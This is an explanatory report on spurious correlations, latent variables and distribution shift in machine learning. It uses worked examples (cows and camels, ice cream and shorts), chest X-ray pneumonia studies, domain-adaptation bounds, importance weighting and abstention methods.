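# Spurious correlations and latent variables as limits on what predictive models can learn from data

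## What are spurious correlations, latent variables and distribution shifts?

A predictive model is a rule for guessing something unknown about a case from recorded facts, such as the diagnosis behind an X-ray, the animal in a photograph, or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Developers fit the model to past examples, and the fitting favours any correlation that improves the guesses, whatever produced it. Some correlations come from a latent variable, which is a cause that influences the data but that nobody recorded. Others come from how the examples were collected. Both sorts can be real in the data at hand and then weaken, vanish or reverse in another hospital, country or year. Machine-learning researchers often call a correlation that fails in this way spurious, and the change in conditions a distribution shift.

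Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, repeat the stock example of a classifier that has to distinguish cows from camels. Photographs mostly show cows on pasture and camels in the desert. A model fitted to these photographs therefore tends to classify the animals by the colour of the ground, and it labels a cow on sand as a camel.

### Predictors and their risk

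X denotes the inputs (also called features or covariates) and Y denotes the target, or label. Each case is a draw from a joint distribution P(X, Y). The target is random even when the inputs are known, since two patients with identical records can have different illnesses. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the same assumption to allow for latent causes and mislabelled examples, which a fixed labelling function would exclude.

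A predictor f turns an input x into a guess f(x), and a loss function puts a number on how bad the guess is. The risk of the predictor is its average loss over the whole distribution:

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(X), Y)]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Developers instead use the n examples they have to compute the empirical risk, (1/n) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i), and look for the model that minimises it. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes ERM as a practical strategy that developers hope will come close to minimising the true risk.

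That hope concerns P, the distribution the training examples come from. Test data from P are matched data, and the expected error on them is R_P(f). Test data from another distribution Q are shifted data, and the expected error on them is R_Q(f), the same average taken over Q. As an invented example, suppose that nine in ten cows and camels stand on their usual ground under P, but only two in ten do under Q. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" then has a risk of 0.1 on matched data and 0.8 on shifted data. Suppose also that a rule based on the animal's build has a risk of 0.15 on both. Given enough examples from P, ERM selects the background rule over the build rule, and a million more photographs from P would not change the selection.

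An environment is a setting where people collect data, such as a hospital, a country or a website, and each environment has its own distribution. An invariant feature, such as the animal's build in this example, has the same relation to the target in every environment under consideration.

### How two variables come to be correlated

"Correlation" here means any statistical dependence between two variables, linear or not. The easiest way to distinguish the possible origins of a correlation is to draw a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects.

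In the simplest case, X causes Y (X → Y). A long drought ruins crops, so rainfall predicts the harvest. Y can also cause X (X ← Y). A disease causes symptoms, so a model that infers the disease from the symptoms is predicting a cause from its effects. The direction doesn't matter for prediction, as long as the correlation holds.

A common cause gives the graph X ← Z → Y. Kyunghyun Cho's lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) takes its example from driving. Someone who knew nothing about cars and watched only the dashboard would notice that the turn indicator and the steering wheel tend to move together. Neither moves the other; the driver's intention to turn moves both. A common cause of this kind is a confounder, and if the data do not include it, it is a latent confounder. In symbols, with a sum over the possible values of Z,

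P(x, y) = Σ_z P(x | z) P(y | z) P(z),

which in general does not equal P(x) P(y), so X and Y are dependent although neither affects the other. The indicator is also a proxy for the intention, that is, an observed variable that carries information about a latent one.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalized this pattern into the common cause principle, which states that if two variables are dependent, one causes the other or a third causes both. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) uses this principle to link correlation and causation. Data sets contain correlations that do not fit the principle, because a data set is rarely the whole population.

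Selection can also make X and Y correlated, when both affect whether a case enters the data: X → S ← Y, where S stands for "selected". *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) gives the example of a college that admits applicants who are good at sport or good at their studies. Among its students the two talents are negatively correlated, because the college has turned away everyone with neither. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes the version known as Berkson's paradox, in which either of two independent diseases is enough to put a person in hospital. If each disease affects one person in ten, 53 per cent of the hospital's patients have the first disease. That share is only 10 per cent among patients with the second disease, but 100 per cent among patients without it. A model fitted to the hospital's records would therefore find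 a very strong negative correlation between the two diseases, even though they are independent in the wider population.

Selection bias can also arise from a shortage of volunteers. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had plenty of samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without detecting the disease.

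Two variables can also be correlated by chance, with no causal link between them. In a small enough sample, the phase of the moon may track air pollution for a few weeks, but the correlation disappears in a new sample. Collecting more data from the same source will remove only this kind of spurious correlation. A larger sample of hospital patients, or of dashboards, only gives a more precise estimate of the misleading correlation.

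### The meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal and comes instead from coincidence or a third variable. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on the subject and found a causal criterion in only 12. The other papers mostly judge a correlation by how it affects the model, and Bell and Wang sort these judgements into four senses. Many papers use several senses, so the counts for each sense add up to more than 287.

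| Sense | A model should use only correlations that ... | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold on data it has not seen | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

Sometimes all four apply. In one well-known case, a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospitals used a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals place the token slightly differently, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others, so the token's position helped predict pneumonia. The token has no bearing on pneumonia, the cue may fail at other hospitals, no doctor would use it, and a missed diagnosis could hurt someone.

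In other cases, a correlation is spurious in one sense but not in another. Online abuse is aimed disproportionately at minority groups, so the correlation between naming such a group and being abusive is stable and passes the test of generalisability. But a filter that relies on it will flag harmless messages that contain the word "gay", which makes the correlation spurious in the sense of harmfulness. Tides and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because the moon affects both. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, yet it is dependable enough that someone could forecast the tides from it. Bell and Wang point out a problem with the test of human-likeness. In fields such as medical diagnosis, many developers want a system that outperforms people, and it may have to work differently from them to do so.

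Formal definitions do not remove the ambiguity. *UNMASK* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, calls an attribute spuriously correlated with a label if knowing the attribute changes the label's probability. Read literally, this definition covers every useful feature, including the word "excellent" in a favourable review. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the class. This is odd, because the attribute does damage by predicting the class in the training set. The survey also gives a better, informal explanation, which is that such features are spurious because their correlations with the label tend to change when real-world distributions shift.

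This report uses "spurious" in the sense of generalisability, which is the sense that matters for what a model can learn from data. From here on, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the target that holds in the training data but can weaken or reverse when conditions change. The definition covers such links whether they arise from a common cause, selection or chance.

Bell and Wang rightly point out that the definition is incomplete, because researchers rarely specify which other conditions they mean. No correlation survives every conceivable change, so without some limit every correlation would be spurious. A correlation can therefore be called spurious only relative to a stated range of environments. If a model will only ever be used on scans from the same three hospitals, with the same patients and the same habits among the technicians, the position of the token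 remains predictive. It may stop being predictive if the model is used at a fourth hospital.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and target y can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y). Researchers distinguish the standard kinds of distribution shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed, as in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

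Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a developer trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and users then send it cartoons. The inputs have changed, but the correct label for any given picture stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends this assumption when the inputs cause the target.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. This typically happens when the target causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak, for example, makes an illness more common without changing its symptoms. Label shift can change the correct prediction for the same input a lot. Suppose that nine in ten people with flu have a cough, against one in ten people without it. When 1 per cent of patients have flu, a patient with a cough has an 8 per cent chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the share of patients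 with flu to 20 per cent, that chance rises to 69 per cent.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). In the strict version, P(X) stays fixed. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, and psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, so the correct label for the same input can differ between places or times. As the flu example shows, label shift usually changes P(Y | X) too, but that change follows from the new P(Y) by Bayes' rule, whereas concept shift in general has no such formula.

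The kind of shift also depends on what counts as X. If cows are photographed in the desert, this is covariate shift when X is the whole photograph, because the scene is unusual but the animal is still plainly a cow. For a model that uses only the colour of the ground, P(Y | X) has changed, because sand used to indicate a camel. Similarly, when a latent variable is missing from the data, a change in that hidden cause can look like a change in the relation between X and Y.

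### Observing a value and setting it

All the probabilities so far describe what is observed without intervention. P(Y | X=x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x. P(Y | do(X=x)) is the distribution of Y that would result if someone intervened to set X to x, so that X's usual causes no longer affected it.

Hardt and Recht illustrate the difference between observing a variable and setting it with an imaginary population in which half the people exercise, and exercise prevents both overweight and heart disease. Among those who do not exercise, a third are overweight and, independently, a third have heart disease. Anyone overweight must be a non-exerciser, so the probability of heart disease given overweight is 1/3. If an intervention made everyone overweight without changing their exercise habits, the probability of heart disease would still be 1/6, as it was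 in the whole population before. Hardt and Recht call two variables confounded when the probability given an observation differs from the probability under an intervention, as it does here. The causal hierarchy theorem limits how far observational data, recorded without anyone deliberately setting the variables, can determine the probability under an intervention.

A correlation can thus be excellent for prediction but useless as a guide to action. Boxers seldom wear glasses, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes, so boxing is a reliable sign of decent eyesight, but boxing lessons will not improve anyone's vision. Giving people lessons would also cause a distribution shift, since the new boxers would differ from the old ones. Decisions based on a model can cause a distribution shift unintentionally. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a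 hypothetical lender whose model is based on a pattern in which applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in trainers default. Once the lender acts on this pattern, all applicants start wearing Oxfords without becoming any more likely to repay.

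## What happens to an accurate predictor when a hidden cause changes?

Suppose that a shop wants to predict which passers-by will buy ice cream (Y = 1), and that its data show only whether each person is wearing shorts (X = 1). Sunshine (Z = 1) makes people more likely to do both, but nobody records the weather. Among people in shorts, 90 per cent buy ice cream if they are in the sun and 25 per cent if they are not:

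P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=1) = 0.90

P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=0) = 0.25

Wearing shorts does not itself change anyone's appetite for ice cream, so the same two figures hold for people in trousers. The causal graph is X ← Z → Y, where Z is a latent confounder.

### One rule in two towns

Without Z, a model can learn only P(Y=1 | X=1), the share of buyers among everyone in shorts. That share is an average of the two figures above, weighted by how many of the people in shorts are in the sun:

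P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.90 × P(Z=1 | X=1) + 0.25 × P(Z=0 | X=1)

In a sunny town where 80 per cent of people in shorts are in the sun, this comes to 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77. In a cloudy town where 20 per cent are, it comes to 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38.

The weights have to be P(Z | X=1). The two probabilities come from an online forum post, which argues that larger models and more data will not fix errors of this kind, but the post weights them by P(Z). P(Z | X=1) differs from P(Z) because people are more likely to wear shorts in the sun. Suppose that 60 per cent of people wear shorts in the sun and 30 per cent wear them otherwise. If 600 of the sunny town's 900 people are in the sun, 360 of them wear shorts, as do 90 of the other 300. So 80 per cent of the people in shorts are in the sun, compared with only 67 per cent of the whole town. Weighting by P(Z) would give 0.68 instead of 0.77.

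The lower number comes from the second weighting, the back-door adjustment, which *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses to calculate the effect of an intervention. It is P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the share of people who would buy ice cream if someone put the whole town in shorts. Wearing shorts doesn't affect whether people buy ice cream, so this is also the share who buy it without the intervention. The forum post's main point still holds after the correction, because P(Z | X=1) also changes with the climate.

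The cloudy town can have exactly the same habits as the other town and differ only in its weather. If only 100 of its 900 people are in the sun, 60 of those 100 wear shorts, and so do 240 of the other 800. So 60 of the 300 people in shorts are in the sun, which is the 20 per cent used above.

In the sunny town, the best rule for a person in shorts is to predict a purchase, which is right 77 per cent of the time. In the cloudy town, the same rule is right 38 per cent of the time, and predicting no purchase would be right 62 per cent of the time.

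As with the cows and camels, more data from the same source would not help. Going from 100 people in shorts to a million would shrink the standard error of the 0.77 estimate from about 0.04 to about 0.0004, but the estimate would still be wrong for the cloudy town.

### Why one relation holds and the other does not

P(Y | X, Z) describes how people respond to the weather. P(Y | X) also depends on how common sunshine is among people in shorts. Moving from one town to the other changes only how common sunshine is, so it changes P(Y | X) but not P(Y | X, Z).

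Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, treat the general case. They imagine a model fitted to patients at hospital P and then used at hospital Q. Both hospitals treat the same hidden subgroups of patients, u, but in different proportions, and everything conditional on the subgroup stays fixed. The gap between the best predictions at the two hospitals is then

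P(Y | X) − Q(Y | X) = Σ_u P(Y | X, u) [P(u | X) − Q(u | X)]

For the two towns this is 0.90 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.39, the difference between 0.77 and 0.38. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that the error remains "regardless of the amount of data". However, if the subgroup makes no difference to Y once X is known, the terms cancel and the error is zero. Their claim that the error is non-zero whenever the distributions of X and of the subgroups both change is therefore too strong.

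Correcting for covariate shift or label shift will still give the wrong answer in this example, because neither standard assumption holds. Covariate shift requires P(Y | X) to stay constant, but it has fallen by half. Label shift requires P(X | Y) to stay constant, but 56 per cent of ice-cream buyers wear shorts in the sunny town and 39 per cent do in the cloudy one.

We have assumed that P(Y | X, Z) stays the same. If ice cream cost twice as much in the cloudy town, fewer people would buy it even in the sun, and the 0.90 would no longer hold. Price would then be a second hidden cause, and we could not detect it from a record of the weather.

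### The value of knowing the town or the weather

An obvious remedy is to collect data in both towns. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for people in shorts, half of them from each town.

| What the model has to go on | Sunny town | Cloudy town | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts only, pooled data | 77 | 38 | 57.5 |
| Shorts and the name of the town | 77 | 62 | 69.5 |
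| Shorts and the weather | 87 | 78 | 82.5 |

Pooling alone does not help here. Buyers make up 57.5 per cent of the pooled data, so ERM predicts a purchase, as it would if trained only on the sunny town's data. The pooled probability is correct for the pool but wrong by almost 20 percentage points in each town. The prediction also depends on the mix of towns. If fewer than about 31 per cent of the examples came from the sunny town, ERM would predict no purchase, and the sunny town would get the bad predictions.

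An environment label lets the model use a different rule in each town. According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), such a label carries information when an unobserved confounder affects Y and is distributed differently across groups, so that P(Y | X) differs from P(Y | X, group). The town's name is a crude proxy for the weather. It cannot distinguish a sunny afternoon from a wet one in the same town, and it does not directly help in a third town that is missing from the training data. Some training methods instead use environment labels to look for relations that hold everywhere.

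If the weather is recorded, a model can use the same rule in both towns, predicting a purchase when it is sunny and no purchase otherwise. This rule is right for 90 per cent of people in sunny weather and 75 per cent of the others, so its accuracy is between 75 and 90 per cent in any town where people respond to the weather in the same way. Adding the town's name does not improve the predictions, and neither does adding whether a person is wearing shorts, since shorts were useful only as a sign of the weather.

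Recording Z during training can help even if nobody records it afterwards. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the correction for this case, which might arise if a hospital collected sensitive details about patients for a study but could not ask for them in routine use. In the ice-cream example, a developer with full records from the sunny town knows that 60 per cent of people wear shorts in the sun and 30 per cent otherwise. If a third of the people in the cloudy town are in shorts, the share s of people in the sun there must satisfy

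0.6s + 0.3(1 − s) = 1/3

so s is 1/9. By Bayes' rule, 20 per cent of the people in shorts are then in the sun, and the probability of a purchase is 0.38. The developer has found the right prediction for the cloudy town by counting shorts, without seeing anyone there buy an ice cream. The calculation works only if habits of dress really are the same in both towns. If Z is missing from the training data as well, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues need further recorded variables and stronger assumptions.

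### Signs of the hospital in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported that the position of the metal token on chest X-rays differs between hospitals. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. The researchers trained image-recognition networks on data from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana data as an outside test.

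They measured performance mainly by the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

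The 0.931 overstates how well the network detected pneumonia. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the two hospitals' pneumonia cases, so knowing which hospital an image came from was enough to rank the patients fairly well. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the images, they got an AUC of 0.861.

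A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Removing the token would not have prevented this, because in a sample of 100 NIH images the network could identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty from most of an image's 49 regions, each taken alone. Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated the portable X-rays of ward patients from those of emergency patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images again.

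Someone had to give the shop's model the name of the town, but here the model could identify the hospital from the image itself. This information improved predictions at the two hospitals in the training data, where it stood in for unrecorded differences between their patients, but the training data hadn't established what it meant for patients in Indiana.

Since the hospitals differed in many ways, Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two training hospitals. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. With the same rate at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

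This is better evidence than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for its two figures overlap. Labelling may also explain some of the original difference in pneumonia rates. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sites used.

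Later studies disagree about how much performance a model loses at a new hospital. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of network on each of four public datasets to recognise five conditions and normal images. One network trained on NIH images had an average AUC of 0.921 on new NIH patients. Its average AUC was 0.723 on images from a Spanish hospital, 0.652 on images from Boston and 0.516 on images from Stanford, which is barely better than guessing. They also found that a classifier could still identify which dataset an image came from almost perfectly.

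Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*) also trained a network on NIH images and tested it at Stanford, but its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. In Hanoi, its average AUC on the findings the datasets shared rose from 0.829 to 0.893. A change of hospital therefore cannot by itself explain Rafferty and Rajan's near-guessing result. The two studies covered different findings and selected their images differently. They also used different labels to score their networks. Rafferty and Rajan's labels were mostly extracted from reports by software, while those for both outside sites in the other study were agreed on by several radiologists. Chapagai and colleagues think these cleaner labels may explain the rise in Hanoi.

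A model can rank patients well at a new hospital and still give poor yes-or-no answers there. Chapagai and colleagues chose cut-off scores on NIH data and kept them when they tested their network on Stanford data. The share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that it caught fell from 42.4 per cent to 0.8 per cent, although its AUC for oedema stayed above 0.82. A change in how common oedema is could not alone have caused this, because under such a change, called label shift, a fixed cut-off catches the same share of cases. Either the data from oedema patients differed at Stanford in ways that affected the network's scores, or the label was used differently at the two sites. In Rafferty and Rajan's study, the cut-offs often failed in the opposite direction. One NIH-trained network flagged nearly everyone in the Boston data, sick or healthy.

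Newer medical models still carry information about the hospital. *Foundation models* are large networks that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to many tasks. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using such models' internal representations of chest X-rays identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 85.7 per cent accuracy, and the institution from 37 options with 46.6 per cent accuracy. A diagnostic model built on these representations could therefore use this information, but the result does not show that it would.

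Cropping images to the medically relevant region, such as the lungs, does not reliably prevent a model from failing on outside datasets. *Mask of Truth* compared models trained on whole medical images, on only the relevant region, and on everything except that region. On outside datasets, the models trained without the relevant region almost always had an AUC close to 0.5, as one would expect if they had relied on signs peculiar to their training data. But the models trained only on that region often did no better, and for pneumonia the models trained on whole images did best.

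## When can learning be guaranteed on data that differ from the training data?

For matched data, learning theory has a precise guarantee, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The definition starts with a hypothesis class H, which is the set of rules the learner may choose from, such as all rules that compare one measurement with a cut-off. Two numbers then set the standard of success. The learner may do worse than the best rule in H by at most ε, and it may miss that target, through an unlucky sample, with probability at most δ. H is learnable if there are a learning method and a sample size n(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution P, the method turns n examples from P into a rule h with

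R_P(h) ≤ min over h′ in H of R_P(h′) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size does not depend on P, so a developer needs to know nothing about P in advance.

Suppose a blood test perfectly separates sick from healthy patients at some unknown cut-off, and a developer picks any cut-off that fits the training sample. The error can exceed 5 per cent only if the sample contains nobody from the 5 per cent of patients just above the true cut-off, or nobody from the 5 per cent just below it. A sample of n patients misses a given group with probability 0.95^n, so with 104 patients the chance of an error above 5 per cent is less than 1 per cent.

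Richer classes need more examples. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension V, the largest number of cases that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For the cut-off rules, V is 1. If H contains a perfect rule, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to V/ε.

All of this concerns errors on P. The chosen cut-off probably still differs from the true one, and the calculation shows only that few patients from P fall between the two. At another hospital, half the patients might fall there, and the rule would misdiagnose them all. Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most guarantees in statistical learning assume that one fixed distribution generates both the training and the test examples.

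### The no-free-lunch theorem

Under the PAC definition, the developer must choose a hypothesis class beforehand. The no-free-lunch theorem is the best-known argument that every method needs some such choice. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with eight kinds of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. Those two can be labelled in four ways, all compatible with the six known labels. Any prediction gets both right in one case, both wrong in another, and one right in the remaining two. Averaged over the four cases, the learner's error is 50 per cent, the same as for any other method, including tossing a coin.

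David Wolpert, who proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) likewise finds no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's choice of hypothesis to another's. On this reading, developers have no more justification for choosing the model that does best on held-out examples than for choosing the one that does worst.

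The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion, because the 50 per cent comes from giving every possible labelling the same weight. This makes the label of each untasted bowl an independent coin toss, so the six tasted bowls carry no information about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that giving every labelling the same weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

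Another version of the theorem, which involves no averaging, states that for every learning method there is some problem on which it does badly and another method does perfectly. How much this matters depends on which problems occur in practice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are far more orderly than random ones. They used neural networks to substantially compress the labels of most of their image and tabular datasets, whereas only about one in a million random strings of labels can be shortened by 21 bits or more.

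Every method still needs an inductive bias, something that leads it to select one solution over others that fit the data equally well. In ERM, the developer supplies much of that bias explicitly by choosing the hypothesis class, and the PAC guarantee is relative to that class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this relative guarantee as a sound justification for ERM.

The theorem also does not address distribution shift. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems that a learner cannot solve from test cases that come from a different distribution than the training data. The cow classifier's task was easy to learn on photographs like those it was trained on, but it still failed on photographs of cows in the desert.

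### A bound on the error after a shift

Call the training distribution the source S and the new one the target T, and write e_S(h) and e_T(h) for the error rates of a rule h on each. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every rule in H satisfies

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Training reduces the source error e_S(h), which a developer can estimate from labelled source data. The divergence term ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between S and T in how often two rules in H disagree, and estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs from both distributions. The joint error λ is the smallest value of e_S(h) + e_T(h) that any single rule in H achieves.

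To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

An example adapted from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, shows how much can depend on λ. Each case is a whole number from 0 to 199. The source contains only the odd numbers, all with label 0, and the target contains only the even numbers, all with label 1. H consists of the rules "label 1 below t, label 0 otherwise". The rule "label everything 0" makes no errors on the source but is wrong on every target case. The divergence term is only 0.01, because any stretch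 of the number line contains almost equal shares of the odd and the even numbers. However, λ, the lowest joint error of any rule in H, is 0.99, so the bound is 0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.

When λ is large, any rule that does well on the source must do badly on the target, because by definition e_S(h) + e_T(h) is at least λ for every rule in H. In the ice-cream example, λ is 0.82 if the shop records only clothing, since the best joint rule is wrong about 41 per cent of people in the sunny town and 40 per cent in the cloudy one. Recording the weather lowers λ to 0.38, so a missing cause can make λ large.

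A large divergence, on the other hand, may be harmless. Recording the weather raises ½ d(S, T) from 0.17 to 0.56, because the towns differ more in their weather than in their clothing. For the rule "predict a purchase when it is sunny", the bound is 0.15 + 0.56 + 0.38 = 1.09, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The rule's actual error in the cloudy town is 0.23. Similarly, if a large neural network can tell almost perfectly which dataset a chest X-ray came from, the divergence term is close to 1, even where a diagnostic model loses little accuracy.

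In lecture slides on a related bound, Tian (2024) splits the target error into the error of the best rule in H, the error added by learning from a finite sample, the change in the labelling rule, and the change in the inputs. Only the second term shrinks as the training set grows.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Estimating λ requires target labels, because e_T(h) is part of its definition. Suppose the even numbers in the example all had label 0 instead of 1. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data would be the same, but λ would be 0 and "label everything 0" would always be right. Ben-David and colleagues turn this argument into a proof. For any prediction on the even numbers, the error rates under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one is 50 per cent or more. A better algorithm or a larger sample doesn't help, because the available data are the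 same under both labellings.

In either version, no number occurs in both source and target, so P(Y | X) is the same in each. The covariate shift assumption and a small divergence are therefore not enough to guarantee learning.

Their other theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the build rule and the ground rule both fit perfectly. A new set of unlabelled photographs shows only cow-shaped animals on sand. Whether build or ground determines the label, the matching rule is right on both sets, so λ is 0 in either case. People know which rule is right, but they cannot have learned it from these data, which are the same in both cases.

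A small divergence and a small λ are together enough to guarantee learning, and adding the covariate shift assumption does not improve the guarantee in this worst-case analysis. The theorems show that a guarantee requires an assumption that cannot be established from source labels and unlabelled target inputs. They do not imply that learning is impossible under most real shifts.

Some developers reduce the divergence by training networks to represent source and target inputs so similarly that a second network cannot tell them apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, warns that whether an input comes from the source or the target may carry information about its label, and that making the representations similar cannot create labels where the source has none.

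### Reweighting the training data

A standard correction works when P(Y | X) stays the same and the training data cover every kind of input that occurs in the target. The first condition is the covariate shift assumption, and Ben-David and colleagues describe the second as a common way of strengthening it. Returning to P for the training distribution and Q for the new one, the derivation takes one step. Write L(x) for a rule's average loss on cases with input x, which is the same under P and Q because P(Y | X) has not changed. Then

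R_Q(f) = Σ_x Q(x) L(x) = Σ_x P(x) [Q(x) / P(x)] L(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each case has the weight w(x) = Q(x) / P(x). In importance weighting, a developer estimates these weights from unlabelled inputs and then chooses the model with the lowest weighted error. If P(x) is zero for some input that occurs under Q, the weight is undefined and the training data contain no cases from which to estimate the error on that input.

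The impossibility paper gives one example in which importance weighting works and another in which it fails. The example in which it works can be restated in medical terms, with invented figures. Patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a treatment works for everyone except those aged 70 to 90. The learner can only choose rules of the form "it works below age t". Ordinary ERM chooses t = 70, which is wrong only about the over-90s, a tenth of the patients. On a ward that admits only over-90s, that rule is always wrong. Importance weighting gives each over-90 in the training data a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 0. The weighted error is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 for t = 70 and 0 for t = 100, so importance weighting chooses t = 100, which is right for the whole ward.

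Now suppose the treatment fails for the over-90s on this ward, perhaps because of another drug that nobody recorded. The weights are the same, so the method again chooses t = 100, which is now always wrong, while unweighted ERM would always have been right. Ben-David and colleagues also note that in realistic problems the same input rarely appears in both samples. Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, for example, so data of this kind can almost never show that P(Y | X) has changed.

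Weighting also reduces the amount of useful training data. In the example, only the 100 or so records from over-90s count, out of 1,000. The ratio Q(x) / P(x) may even have no upper limit, a case that *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) aims to handle. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often much easier to obtain.

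### Allowing the model to abstain

A model that may decline to answer does not have to guess between the build rule and the ground rule. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for this setting that uses labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. The algorithm assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to H and is the same for P and Q.

The algorithm first fits a rule h by ERM. It then searches H for another rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new cases. It withholds predictions on the cases where the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule remains. If h were still wrong on many of the remaining new cases, the search would not have ended, because the true rule is in H, agrees with h on the training examples, and would disagree with h on those cases. Given a batch with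 many cows on sand, the algorithm would withhold predictions for them, because the build rule and the ground rule agree on every training photograph but disagree on these.

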